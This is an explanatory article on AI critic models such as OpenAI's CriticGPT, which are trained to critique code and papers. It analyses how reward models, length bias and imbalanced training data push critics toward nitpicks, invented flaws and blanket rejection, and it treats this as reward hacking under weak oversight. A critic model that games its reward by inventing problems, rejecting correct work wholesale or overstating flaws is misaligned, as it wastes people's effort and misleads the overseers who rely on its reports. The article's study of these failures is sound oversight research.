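# Why training pushes AI critic models toward nitpicks and invented problems

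## What are critic models, nitpicks and invented problems?

A critic model, or critic, is a language model that takes a question and an answer and writes a critique describing what is wrong with the answer. The answer usually comes from another language model, called the generator. Software companies use critics to review new code, conferences have tried them on submitted papers, and AI developers use them to help the people whose ratings are used to train other models.

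A good critique names flaws that exist and matter. A nitpick is a complaint that is true but too minor to matter for the task, such as a remark about variable names in a program that deletes the wrong files. An invented problem is a reported flaw that the answer doesn't have, which researchers also call a hallucinated bug or a fake problem. Ordinary chatbots produce both when a user asks them to find fault. Some ways of training a critic make both more common, while others make the critic more likely to leave out real flaws.

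Critics exist because developers train chatbots partly on human judgement. People score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This works only as far as people can tell good answers from bad. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, argued that raters who don't check carefully may teach a model to write answers that look good but are systematically flawed. Their remedy, having a model critique the answers, assumes that checking a complaint is easier than finding the flaw. Someone who would never have spotted a bug on line 40 may need only a minute to confirm it once a critic has pointed it out. Researchers call this approach scalable oversight, which means supervising models on tasks that people can't evaluate well alone.

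The other reason is that AI systems now produce more code than people can thoroughly check, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that OpenAI's review model reads every pull request (a proposed change to a codebase) inside the company. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, cite telemetry from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose 91% in teams that had adopted AI heavily.

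An invented problem spoils the bargain. The reader either spends time disproving it or believes it and "fixes" something that worked.

### From example critiques to reinforcement learning

To train a critic model, developers usually start with a general language model that can already read code and prose. They collect example critiques and train the model to reproduce them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The examples can come from people or from a stronger model. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) describes a critic model for machine-learning research ideas that learned first from about 11,000 critiques by Google's Gemini.

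*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used human ratings to train CriticGPT, its critic for code. The critic writes several critiques of the same answer, and paid raters score them from 1 to 7. A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict the raters' overall rankings from the text alone, so that it can score new critiques without human raters.

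The last stage is reinforcement learning. In each of many rounds, the critic writes critiques, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the critic so that high-scoring critiques become more likely. The score is the only feedback the critic receives at this stage. If a confident false complaint scores better than no complaint, training will favour false complaints, even though no rater wanted them. Raising the measured reward without doing the intended task any better is called reward hacking.

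Rewards can also come from sources other than ratings. After its supervised stage, the critic in *Verify Less, Evolve More* received +1 when its verdict on an idea matched the result of running the idea, and −1 otherwise. A verdict is the critic's overall decision or score, as distinct from the reasons it gives. In other designs, the reward depends on a judge, a model that reads the answer and the critique and decides whether the answer is right.

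### One function, several kinds of complaint

McAleese and colleagues print some of CriticGPT's critiques at the end of their paper, and one of them is a good place to see the kinds of complaint side by side. The task was to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses anything outside the directory "/safedir". Stripped to its core, GPT-4's solution works like this:

```python
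full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError("outside /safedir")
return open(full_path, "r")
```

CriticGPT's first comment found a serious flaw. The check compares characters rather than directories, so a file in a neighbouring directory called "/safedir_backup" passes because its path also begins with "/safedir". The documentation for CodeQL, a tool that scans code for security holes, lists the same mistake in Java as *Partial path traversal vulnerability from remote*, with a severity of 9.3. CriticGPT also mentioned symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another location. That hole is real too, but the first repair CriticGPT suggested, comparing the two paths directory by directory, would close only the neighbouring-directory hole. Leaving out this comment would have been a missed flaw, the failure that matters most when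 people rely on a critic to catch what they can't.

The objection in the second comment, that the function opens files only for reading, is accurate, but the task didn't require writing to them. Programmers call this sort of remark a "nit". Google's *How to write code review comments* suggests the label "Nit" for points where "Technically you should do it, but it won't hugely impact things". The guide recommends such labels because an author may otherwise take every comment as mandatory.

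CriticGPT also warned that the way the function opens files could create "unintended vulnerabilities", although read-only access gives a caller less power. A third comment pointed out that the program prints its error messages, which can leak internal details, but exaggerated this into "undefined behavior or security risks". This is overstated severity, where a complaint is partly true but makes the problem sound more serious than it is. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic overstated the other issues in this code. Its closing line told the reader that all of them must be addressed, without distinguishing a security hole from a quibble about file modes.

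None of the three comments is a pure invention. A purely invented comment would be "An attacker can escape the directory with the path /safedir/../etc/passwd." This claim is false because the first line of the function resolves the ".." and turns the path into "/etc/passwd", which fails the check. But attacks of this form are common, so a reader who doesn't know what `os.path.abspath` does could easily accept the claim.

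Inventions are not always this easy to tell from exaggerations. Another printed critique concerns a short encryption program. According to its caption, at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but the caption doesn't identify which. One comment is that the program imports its encryption library under the name "Crypto" instead of the "preferred" name "Cryptodome", and so risks a clash with an older library. According to PyCryptodome's *Installation* page, both names are supported, but "Crypto" does clash with the older library and is recommended only for applications with an isolated environment. The other comment is that the program discards the tag that would reveal tampering with the message, which is true. The first comment is more likely to be the hallucination, but the risk it describes is real. Raters face the same difficulty. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed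 much more on whether a critique named a known bug than on whether it contained nitpicks.

Working developers and scientists receive complaints of all these kinds. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) sorted developers' responses to review comments by AI agents. It put 63 discussions under factual errors or false positives, and another 4 under suggestions based on fabricated assumptions about the code. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a trial at the AI conference AAAI in which survey respondents preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, but judged the AI reviews more likely to overemphasize minor issues.

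### Precision and recall

Precision and recall summarize how well a critic does. Precision is the share of its claimed flaws that are real, and recall is the share of the real flaws that it reports. Invented problems lower precision, and missed flaws lower recall.

Suppose a critic makes five claims about the "/safedir" program:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Files in "/safedir_backup" pass the check | Real, serious |
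| The function can't open files for writing | Real, nitpick |
| The program prints error details | Real, nitpick |
| "/safedir/../etc/passwd" passes the check | Invented |
| The program never imports the `os` module | Invented (it does so in its first line) |

Suppose also that the program has four real flaws, the three in the table and the symbolic-link flaw, which this critic missed. Three of the critic's five claims describe real flaws, so its precision is 3/5, or 60%. It reported three of the four real flaws, so its recall is 3/4, or 75%. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or about 67% here.

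In these figures, nitpicks count as full successes. If only serious flaws count, the same critique has one hit in five claims and finds one of two serious flaws, so its precision drops to 20% and its recall to 50%. Any published precision figure therefore depends on what counted as a flaw, and also on where the list of real flaws came from. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same arithmetic but takes human critiques as the reference, so a correct complaint that no human wrote counts against the critic.

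An F1 score also doesn't show whether an improved critic raises fewer false alarms or catches more errors. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) reports that training raised a small critic's F1 from 69.51% to 78.16% at spotting answers that misquote data from tables, and either change could produce a gain like that.

Precision or recall alone can mislead. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that the best AI reviewer caught 71, a recall of 71%. Litvak did not measure false positives, so we don't know how many false complaints that reviewer made. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, found that 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, were useful, but that it detected only 8.1% of the known defects. Their usefulness measure is looser than precision because it also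 credits constructive suggestions about style.

Across different systems, high recall doesn't have to come with many invented problems. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers of scientific papers, a system called Reviewer2 found 64% of critical flaws, while human reviewers found 31%. About 3.6% of the flaws Reviewer2 listed were hallucinated, compared with about 16.2% for another system, CycleReviewer. All the hallucinated flaws were minor.

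Researchers can also count errors when a critic gives a verdict. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 code patches at three levels of effort, with instructions to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. The models accepted a wrong patch in 290 of 495 reviews and rejected a correct one in 27 of 315. Some of the 290 acceptances may be defensible, because the task description may not require what the failing test checks for 32 of the 55 wrong patches. Even so, these critics accepted wrong patches far more often than they rejected correct ones.

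### The 2022 critic and its forced critiques

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, built the direct predecessor of CriticGPT. They trained one model both to write short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise those summaries. They split the work into separate tasks: judging whether an answer has any flaws ("critiqueability"), describing a flaw ("critique"), judging from the question and answer whether a critique is valid and helpful ("helpfulness"), and rewriting the answer in light of a critique. The training data for the summaries included about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 helpfulness judgements.

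The split matters because the critique task gave the model no way to report that an answer had no flaws. Every critique in the training data followed the word "Yes", the label for an answer with flaws. To get a new critique, the researchers supplied the "Yes" and let the model continue, even if the answer was perfect. For filtering, they could use the critiqueability score to decide whether to ask for a critique and the helpfulness score to decide whether to keep it. Each score was the probability the model gave to "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

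In one of their randomly chosen samples, the model was asked for three approaches to accompanying Bach's motets. It listed three in a complete sentence and gave its answer a critiqueability score of just 0.178, meaning it found little to criticize. One of the critiques it was forced to write said the answer could be phrased as a complete sentence, which it already was. That critique got a helpfulness score of 0.038. Another, that the answer should explain what "a cappella" means, scored much higher, at 0.505. A human labeler rejected both.

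The filter let nitpicks through. One summary of a woman's family gave her parents, her husband and the number of her children. A critique that it left out the children's names scored 0.948, and the labeler accepted it. The score estimates whether a person would call a critique valid and helpful, so a critique that points out a small but real omission can easily score high. Saunders and colleagues suspected that their helpfulness model might mainly favour nit-picky critiques over severe ones, and proposed training a model of severity.

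The critiques still helped people find flaws. Labelers listed as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some could see up to eight model-written critiques, sorted by helpfulness score, and they found about 50% more flaws than those without critiques. The increase was largest for minor flaws, but they also found more major and critical ones.

To check whether labelers were just accepting whatever the model suggested, the researchers used summaries whose writers had deliberately planted a subtle flaw. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers judged 71% of the critiques valid when labelers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra complaints were about as sound as the ones people found unaided. This is fairly good evidence that the model wasn't inventing problems on a large scale, though it relies on writers judging complaints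 about their own summaries, and a valid complaint can still be a nitpick.

Saunders and colleagues trained this critic only by imitation, without reinforcement learning. They noted that it was therefore unlikely to write critiques that no human labeler would have written.

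## Why can adding another complaint raise a critic's reward?

Reinforcement learning removes that restraint. A doubtful complaint can then raise the critic's reward, because it gets some credit if it's true or if nobody checks it, and is penalized only if somebody checks it and finds it false.

### The expected reward of one more claim

A small model makes this precise. It's only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Suppose a critic has finished its critique and could add one more claim, which is true with probability p. The rater checks the claim with probability q. An unchecked claim earns u, because it makes the critique look a little more useful. A checked claim earns g if it's true and costs k if it's false. The expected reward for adding the claim is then:

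(1 − q)u + q(pg − (1 − p)k)

Suppose u = 0.2, g and k are both 1, and a weak claim has p = 0.2. The claim loses 0.6 on average if the rater always checks and gains 0.2 if the rater never does. If the rater checks with probability q, the expected reward is 0.2 − 0.8q, which is positive whenever q is below 0.25. So adding a claim that is false four times out of five still raises the critic's expected reward if the rater checks fewer than one claim in four.

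Leaving the claim out earns nothing, so the same formula shows how likely a claim must be before it's worth making:

| Share of claims the rater checks | A claim pays if its chance of being true is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 20% |
| Under about 17% | 0% (even a certain invention pays) |

Long critiques can also lower q. Suppose the rater has time to check only two claims, picked at random, however many the critique makes. A critique with two weak claims loses 1.2 in reward, one with eight breaks even, and one with twenty gains 2.4. Each weak claim after the second adds 0.2, because the rater still checks only two.

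A nitpick that is 95% likely to be true has an expected reward of 0.2 + 0.7q, so more checking raises its expected reward. A rater who checks only whether claims are true will therefore discourage invented problems but encourage nitpicks. To discourage both, the rater also has to judge whether a true claim matters, and give a trivial one little or negative credit.

The same arithmetic can make a critic report too few problems. If the penalty for a false claim is 4 instead of 1 and the rater checks everything, making a claim raises the critic's expected reward only when the claim is more than 80% likely to be true. The critic would then get a higher expected reward by not mentioning a security hole it is 70% sure of.

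Real scoring is more complicated than this. Raters usually score a whole critique, and one absurd claim may lower their opinion of the rest, which amounts to a larger k. Training makes extra claims more common if critiques that contain them score higher, without the critic calculating whether to add them.

### Credit for coverage, and claims that are hard to check

Some scoring systems mainly reward coverage, or recall. In the extreme case, the reward counts hits on a list of known flaws and ignores everything else. That sets k to zero, so adding a claim can't lower the reward. If each claim has an independent 20% chance of naming the one known flaw, a critique with five claims finds it 67% of the time and one with ten finds it 89% of the time. In practice, OpenAI found that CriticGPT was more likely to catch a bug when it made more claims.

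It is still reasonable to want a critic to catch as many real problems as it can, because missing a security flaw that exposes private files is usually worse than wasting a minute of a programmer's time. The problem is rewarding the critic for reporting real problems without penalizing it for reporting false ones.

Another problem arises when some claims are much harder to check than others. Anyone can test whether "/safedir/../etc/passwd" gets past a program's path check by running the program. A claim that the program will corrupt data when thousands of people use it at once may take a day to test. If both claims are false, the second is more likely to go unchecked and still be rewarded. Training can therefore push a critic toward claims that are hard to check, even if it doesn't make the critic more willing to guess.

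McAleese and colleagues warned that raters may struggle to validate critiques that make obscure claims, which is one reason they had contractors insert known bugs into the code. Raters agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a known bug. But raters can use the description only to check whether a critique found that bug. If the critique makes four other claims, they still have to check each one.

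### Length and the look of thoroughness

The credit a critique gets for unchecked claims also depends on how it looks. The strongest evidence that length alone earns credit comes from critiques written by people. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomized trial at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. The researchers padded ten reviews of submitted papers from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding useful content, for instance by repeating the summary in other sections or pasting in the paper's abstract. Then 458 people who had reviewed or overseen reviews for the conference each rated either the original or the padded version of one of these reviews.

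The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a 7-point scale. Coverage scores rose the most of any criterion, by 0.83 points on a 5-point scale, even though the padded reviews covered nothing new. Raters also scored them 0.31 points higher on how well supported they were. Coverage ratings may therefore partly reflect length.

Goldberg and colleagues' trial shows that experts give credit for useless text. But the added text contained no new complaints, true or false, so the trial didn't measure how much experts would take off for a false claim buried in a long list.

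They also found that authors rated reviews that recommended rejecting their paper 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended accepting it, after adjusting for the reviews' length and quality. If the people whose work a critic examines also rate the critic, it may learn to go easy on them.

The evidence is weaker for AI judges of critiques. In *MM-CRITIC*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score critiques of answers to questions that included images. The judge compared each critique with a reference critique whose score was fixed at 8 out of 10. Models that wrote longer critiques tended to get higher scores. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters averaged 8.2, while one more than twice its size averaged 6.9, though the two were about equally good at deciding whether an answer was correct (82.9% and 83.4%). The paper linked the smaller model's higher score to its longer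 critiques. But it didn't test the effect of length on its own, and a longer critique may explain an error better.

A critic can also look thorough without repeating itself. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) describes peer reviews with 40 numbered weaknesses followed by 40 matching questions. One item was "Performance in multilingual scenarios is not tested", and another was that the paper didn't give the speed on different hardware. Complaints like these are easy to produce because every paper leaves something untested, and they're often true. They look specific, but a reader has to get through all 40 to find out whether any matter.

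*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports that survey respondents in the AAAI trial rated AI reviews as more thorough than human reviews but somewhat more likely to contain technical errors. The thoroughness was at least partly real, since the AI reviews' biggest advantage was in finding technical errors in the papers.

Most recent studies of length bias concern ordinary answers instead of critiques, and they disagree. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve AI judges with human raters on the same pairs of answers. On average, the judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and the humans 60.2%. For overall quality, the gap between judges and humans was close to zero when the answers had similar lengths, but 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long. The longer answers may also have differed in content, as with the critiques in MM-CRITIC.

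Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no length bias. The correlation between the answers' difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Newer models can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because four judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, appear in both. The studies also used different answers, instructions and measures, and Norman and colleagues tested only one set of instructions for comparing answers.

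*Judging the Judges* (2026) suggests that the bias toward longer answers varies a lot by model. Some judges favored longer answers regardless of content. Claude and GPT-4o marked answers down for added filler but still preferred complete answers to truncated ones, as a developer would want. Length may be only part of the problem, though. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that AI judges of answers about images favored answers that seemed more informative. The judges did fairly well when the more informative answer was wrong in about a third of cases, but barely better than chance when it was wrong in half.

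None of these studies added one false or trivial complaint to a critique and measured how the score changed, which would come closest to measuring the reward for an extra claim. Goldberg and colleagues come nearest to that experiment for human raters, while the MM-CRITIC result for an AI judge is only a correlation. A preference for longer critiques plausibly encourages nitpicking and invention in AI critics, but these studies don't establish how strong the effect is.

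### When most of the training answers are flawed

If most of the answers a critic sees in training are wrong, even a vague suspicion is usually right. The critic can then learn to complain on weak evidence and keep doing so when most answers are correct.

Suppose a warning sign, such as a skipped step in a calculation, appears in 60% of flawed answers and 20% of sound ones. If 80 of every 100 answers in training are flawed, the sign appears in 48 flawed answers and 4 sound ones. A critic that objects whenever it sees the sign will then be correct in 92% of its objections. If the same critic is later used where only 20 of every 100 answers are flawed, the sign appears in 12 flawed answers and 16 sound ones. Only 43% of its objections are now correct, even though it reads the answers as well as before.

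Training can make this worse by teaching the critic to ignore the sign altogether. Here is how many verdicts per 100 answers each strategy gets right:

| Share of answers that are flawed | Reject every answer | Reject only answers with the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (in training) | 80 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 70 |
| 20% (in use) | 20 | 76 |

If the reward counts correct verdicts, the best of these strategies in training is to reject everything. In use, the critic then rejects 80 sound answers out of every 100, and if it also has to give reasons, it must fault each one with a nitpick or an invented problem. The opposite imbalance is just as bad. If only 20% of the training answers are flawed, approving everything gets 80 of every 100 verdicts right and scores higher than using the sign.

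This collapse happens in real training runs. *RL Tango* (2025) describes training a generator together with a verifier, a critic that ends by judging each solution correct or incorrect. The generator's early solutions were mostly wrong, and the verifier quickly learned to call every solution incorrect. To correct this, *RL Tango* weights each kind of solution by the inverse square root of its frequency, so the rarer kind counts more. With the 80:20 split above, each sound answer would count twice as much as a flawed one. Both strategies would then score 80, so this correction only just removes the advantage of rejecting everything.

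Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, saw an even starker collapse in a small Llama model. They trained it without the correct answers, instead treating the most common answer among its attempts as correct. In one version of the training, the verifier came to accept almost none of the correct answers and reject nearly all of the wrong ones. They attributed this to the "correct" attempts all looking much alike while the wrong ones varied, which led the model to learn the features of wrong answers and stop recognizing right ones.

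Pan and colleagues' method trains on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers and didn't collapse. In a different small model, it raised the share of wrong answers filtered out from about 22% to nearly 50%, while the share of correct answers discarded stayed around 5%. But they also changed the reinforcement learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance.

Mostly flawed data doesn't always do harm, though. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a direct test with supervised training, in which a model learned to imitate critiques that had led to a correct solution. Each version used 10,000 examples and differed only in the mix of good and bad solutions:

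| Good to bad solutions in training | Accuracy of corrected answers | F1 for finding errors |
|---|---|---|
| 75:25 | 55.1% | 38.1% |
| 50:50 | 56.8% | 40.2% |
| 25:75 | 56.6% | 41.0% |

The model trained mostly on bad solutions had about the same F1 score as the one trained on an even mix, and a higher score than the one trained mostly on good solutions. This F1 score combines accuracy on flawed answers with accuracy on correct ones, so a critic that rejected every answer would score badly.

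The training method may explain the difference. Imitation gives the critic a particular critique to reproduce for each answer, so rejecting every answer wouldn't match the examples for sound ones. Under reinforcement learning, a critic can get most of the available reward by rejecting every answer. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require running both methods on the same data.

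The rest of the reward also matters. McAleese and colleagues judged that CriticGPT, after reinforcement learning alone, was *more* conservative than ordinary ChatGPT, with higher precision and lower recall. This was despite most of its training examples containing bugs that people had inserted, which could have taught it to find fault with everything. They had instructed raters to favor accurate, concise critiques without nitpicks, and this may have outweighed the effect of the data. In their experiments on artificial tasks such as addition, Saunders and colleagues avoided such an imbalance in the data by training a model to tell whether an answer had flaws on a set where exactly half of the answers were wrong.

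### Bad incentives or limited ability?

A critic can also invent problems because it reasons badly. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example from a model with no special training as a verifier. The model called an elapsed time of 140 hours incorrect, then calculated the correct time as 5 days and 20 hours, "or 140 hours, which is correct". It ended by endorsing the student's final answer but still gave the verdict "incorrect". A reward for complaining is an unlikely cause, since the model withdrew its own complaint.

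More reasoning can reduce such errors. In *Counsel* (2026), people checked critiques that AI judges had written about the work of AI agents. At its high reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B reached a precision of only 60% on one set of tasks and 58% on another. At its low setting, the checkers more often marked its critiques as poorly reasoned or as complaints it shouldn't have raised. Both settings use the same trained model, so the difference comes from how much it reasoned. The false complaints that remained at the high setting could come from either cause.

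In the model above, a critic's ability determines how well it can tell likely claims from unlikely ones, and the reward determines how likely a claim must be before the critic makes it. A weak critic tends to both raise false alarms and miss real flaws. Changing the reward reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Pan and colleagues' verifier, for example, caught nearly every wrong answer but also rejected nearly every right one. A developer can detect this tradeoff by running the critic on the same answers before and after reinforcement learning and counting both kinds of error.

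Another test is to ask the critic separately whether its own complaint is valid. Saunders and colleagues, for instance, trained a model that made a baseless complaint about a complete sentence because the task forced it to write a complaint. The model then gave that complaint a very low helpfulness score. More reasoning would do little for a critic that can already identify a bad complaint but has to make one anyway. If the reward favors unchecked claims, a more capable critic might get better at finding claims that raters won't check.

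## What happened when OpenAI trained a critic on human ratings?

OpenAI published CriticGPT in June 2024. Its training met several of the conditions that should make a critic complain too much: its reward came from people's ratings, and most of the programs it saw had bugs. Yet after reinforcement learning, it made fewer false and trivial complaints than ordinary ChatGPT, though it could also miss more naturally occurring bugs.

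The critic, a model from the GPT-4 family, is now outdated. Trębacz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice", though it shaped the methods behind OpenAI's later code reviewer. The study is still useful because McAleese and colleagues reported how both the raters and the critic behaved, and trained comparison models that help show which parts of the method mattered.

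### Planting the bugs

Almost all the programs came from the questions and answers OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT. A contractor took an answer that was mostly Python code, edited it to introduce a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had just caught it in a code review. In one example the user had asked for a function that makes a list of n empty lists:

```python
# ChatGPT's version
return [[] for _ in range(n)]

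# After the contractor's edit
return [[]] * n
```

Both versions print the same thing at first. But the edited one makes a single list and refers to it n times, so anything added to one of the lists shows up in all of them.

The contractors also had to make the bugs hard to find. They could run a critic on the edited program, and OpenAI asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this requirement, but the bugs still became noticeably subtler. OpenAI replaced the critic twice during the project, so the contractors designed many of the bugs to fool ChatGPT and many others to fool an early CriticGPT.

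Edits like these might leave a giveaway that a critic could learn to spot without understanding the code. To check, OpenAI trained classifiers to tell edited programs from unedited ones, and the small ones did poorly. Even the largest did not reliably predict which bugs critics could find. In the 10% of cases where it was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

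### Six questions and one reward

After planting a bug, the same contractor compared four critiques of the program side by side. Models had written three of them, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. The form had six questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7:

| What the rater judged | 1 meant | 7 meant |
|---|---|---|
| Did the critique point out the known bug? | Definitely missed it | Definitely included it |
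| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Missed some | Mentioned them all |
| Does it have at least one nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it have at least one fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it compared with the others? | The worst | The best |

The reward model learned to predict only the overall ranking from the last question. OpenAI used the answers about nitpicks and invented problems to measure its critics, but an invented problem lowered the reward only to the extent that it made raters rank the whole critique lower. The raters were therefore setting the penalty k in the previous section's formula themselves, case by case.

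Deciding which of two critiques is better isn't always easy. McAleese and colleagues give the example of one critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and another that makes two minor quibbles and no errors. The first is partly wrong but arguably more useful. OpenAI's instructions didn't resolve this, because they asked raters to favor critiques that were both comprehensive and concise, and a critique can't always be both.

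Each rater had also written one of the four critiques. Raters usually scored their own higher than independent raters did, although they sometimes admitted that a model's critique was more helpful or more complete. When OpenAI evaluated the finished critic, it made sure that nobody rated their own work.

### Why the known bug mattered

Suppose a critique of the list function makes three complaints, all about naming and comments. A rater who hasn't noticed the shared list may think this is a decent review, while a rater who planted that bug knows at once that the critique missed the one problem that mattered. Without a known bug, a rater can reward a critic for finding something but can't easily tell what it missed.

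This fits the earlier finding that a known bug made raters agree more. Without one, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, and the reward depended on that judgement. They disagreed most on poorly rated ChatGPT answers taken straight from the training data.

Other researchers have measured the same difficulty. In a 2025 evaluation for *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, three PhD students chose between critiques, and any two of them agreed only 58.5% to 63% of the time. When they chose between the revised answers that the critiques had led to, they agreed 73.5% to 79.5% of the time.

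Agreement rates can be used to estimate how often raters pick the worse critique. Suppose one critique in each pair really is better, and each rater independently picks it with probability a. Two raters then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree 60% of the time, a is about 0.72, so more than a quarter of the individual choices are wrong. A reward model trained on these choices has to learn from very noisy data. If the mistakes systematically favor something, such as longer critiques, the model may learn to favor it too.

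Severity, which separates a nitpick from a problem worth fixing, is especially hard to agree on. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked two experienced developers to grade the severity of code-review issues from 1 to 3. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.315, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They chose opposite extremes for only 5% of the issues, so most of their disagreements were between neighboring grades. *PaperCritic* (2026) reports somewhat better agreement, 0.597, among three experts who judged 226 points from reviews of scientific papers. These experts graded each point's soundness and its relation to the paper's claims, as well as its severity.

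Deciding whether a comment matches a known bug is much easier. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a test for AI code reviewers from bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed. They didn't use human review comments as the answer key, partly because those include nitpicks. On 40 samples, people and a panel of AI judges agreed on whether a comment had found the bug with a kappa of 0.89. The studies used different material and measures, so comparing 0.315 with 0.89 is only a rough guide, but the gap is consistent with OpenAI's results.

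OpenAI also tried training critics without the planted bugs, using only raters' comparisons of critiques on unmodified code. With the compute OpenAI had allotted, these critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspected that disagreement among the raters had produced a worse reward model.

This is the best evidence that the planted bugs helped, but GPT-4 scored these critics in place of human raters, and OpenAI gave no separate results for nitpicks, invented problems and missed flaws. Removing the planted bugs took information away from the raters, but it also left the critics with fewer serious flaws to learn from, because many unmodified answers have no severe problems.

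### CriticGPT against people and ChatGPT

OpenAI tested the finished critic on two sets of programs. One had planted bugs like those in training. The other had natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and an earlier rater had pointed out. The natural bugs were generally less severe and easier for people to spot. The human critiques came from contractors who reported a median of five years' experience in Python. They could run the code and look things up, and typically spent around 50 minutes on each critique.

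On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. OpenAI reports margins of error of 2 or 3 points, but these are 69% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals. OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives the ChatGPT figure as 63% and attributes part of the preference to CriticGPT's producing fewer nitpicks and invented problems. On planted bugs, raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

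The models also caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know the library a program used, and some of the bugs were very hard to find.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques even though both CriticGPT and ChatGPT produced nitpicks and invented problems at a much higher rate than people did. CriticGPT's rate was substantially lower than ChatGPT's, but McAleese and colleagues still called it "quite high". Raters evidently accepted some bad complaints in exchange for more complete critiques. Length may also have helped, as it did in the peer-review experiment described earlier, and McAleese and colleagues warned that style can inflate preference scores.

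Raters may also prefer a critique that wouldn't persuade a programmer to change the code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by people. The study covered systems other than OpenAI's critic. Its figures don't measure how often the AI was wrong, because a programmer may have reasons to ignore a correct suggestion.

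OpenAI then tried the critic on answers that a rater had already called flawless, most of which didn't involve code. Whenever the critic claimed to have found a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a rating that low to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless.

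This shows that the critic could find mistakes people had missed, even on subjects it hadn't trained on. But it didn't necessarily make people four times as good at finding them, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to, and the 6% doesn't appear to come from the same selection. If the critic had objected to half of all the answers, for example, those with problems confirmed this way would make up 12% of all answers.

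In the other 76% of answers the critic complained about, the complaint was either wrong or too minor to change the rating much. We can't tell how many were nitpicks and how many were inventions. As the earlier arithmetic about warning signs showed, some false alarms are expected when nearly all the answers are good. Sorting the critiques with the reward model helped somewhat. When OpenAI prioritized answers whose critiques scored highly, people found more real problems and saw fewer invented ones.

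The critics did worse on difficult programming-competition problems. OpenAI showed contractors two solutions to a problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, with an AI critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. The critiques did not significantly change how often they chose correctly.

Unlike the preference scores, this experiment directly measured whether a critic helped people reach the right answer. But it used an early critic that had one attempt at each critique, while ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve problems this hard. McAleese and colleagues attributed the result to this mismatch. The result only shows what that critic could find in 2024. In Yang and colleagues' test of ordinary code review, the best agent's top five comments identified 71.9% of the known bugs in July 2026, up from 47.7% for the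 best agent five months earlier.

### Letting people edit the critiques

People can remove bad complaints before anyone else sees them. To test this, OpenAI gave contractors a critique written by CriticGPT and let them edit it freely. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded comments or added their own.

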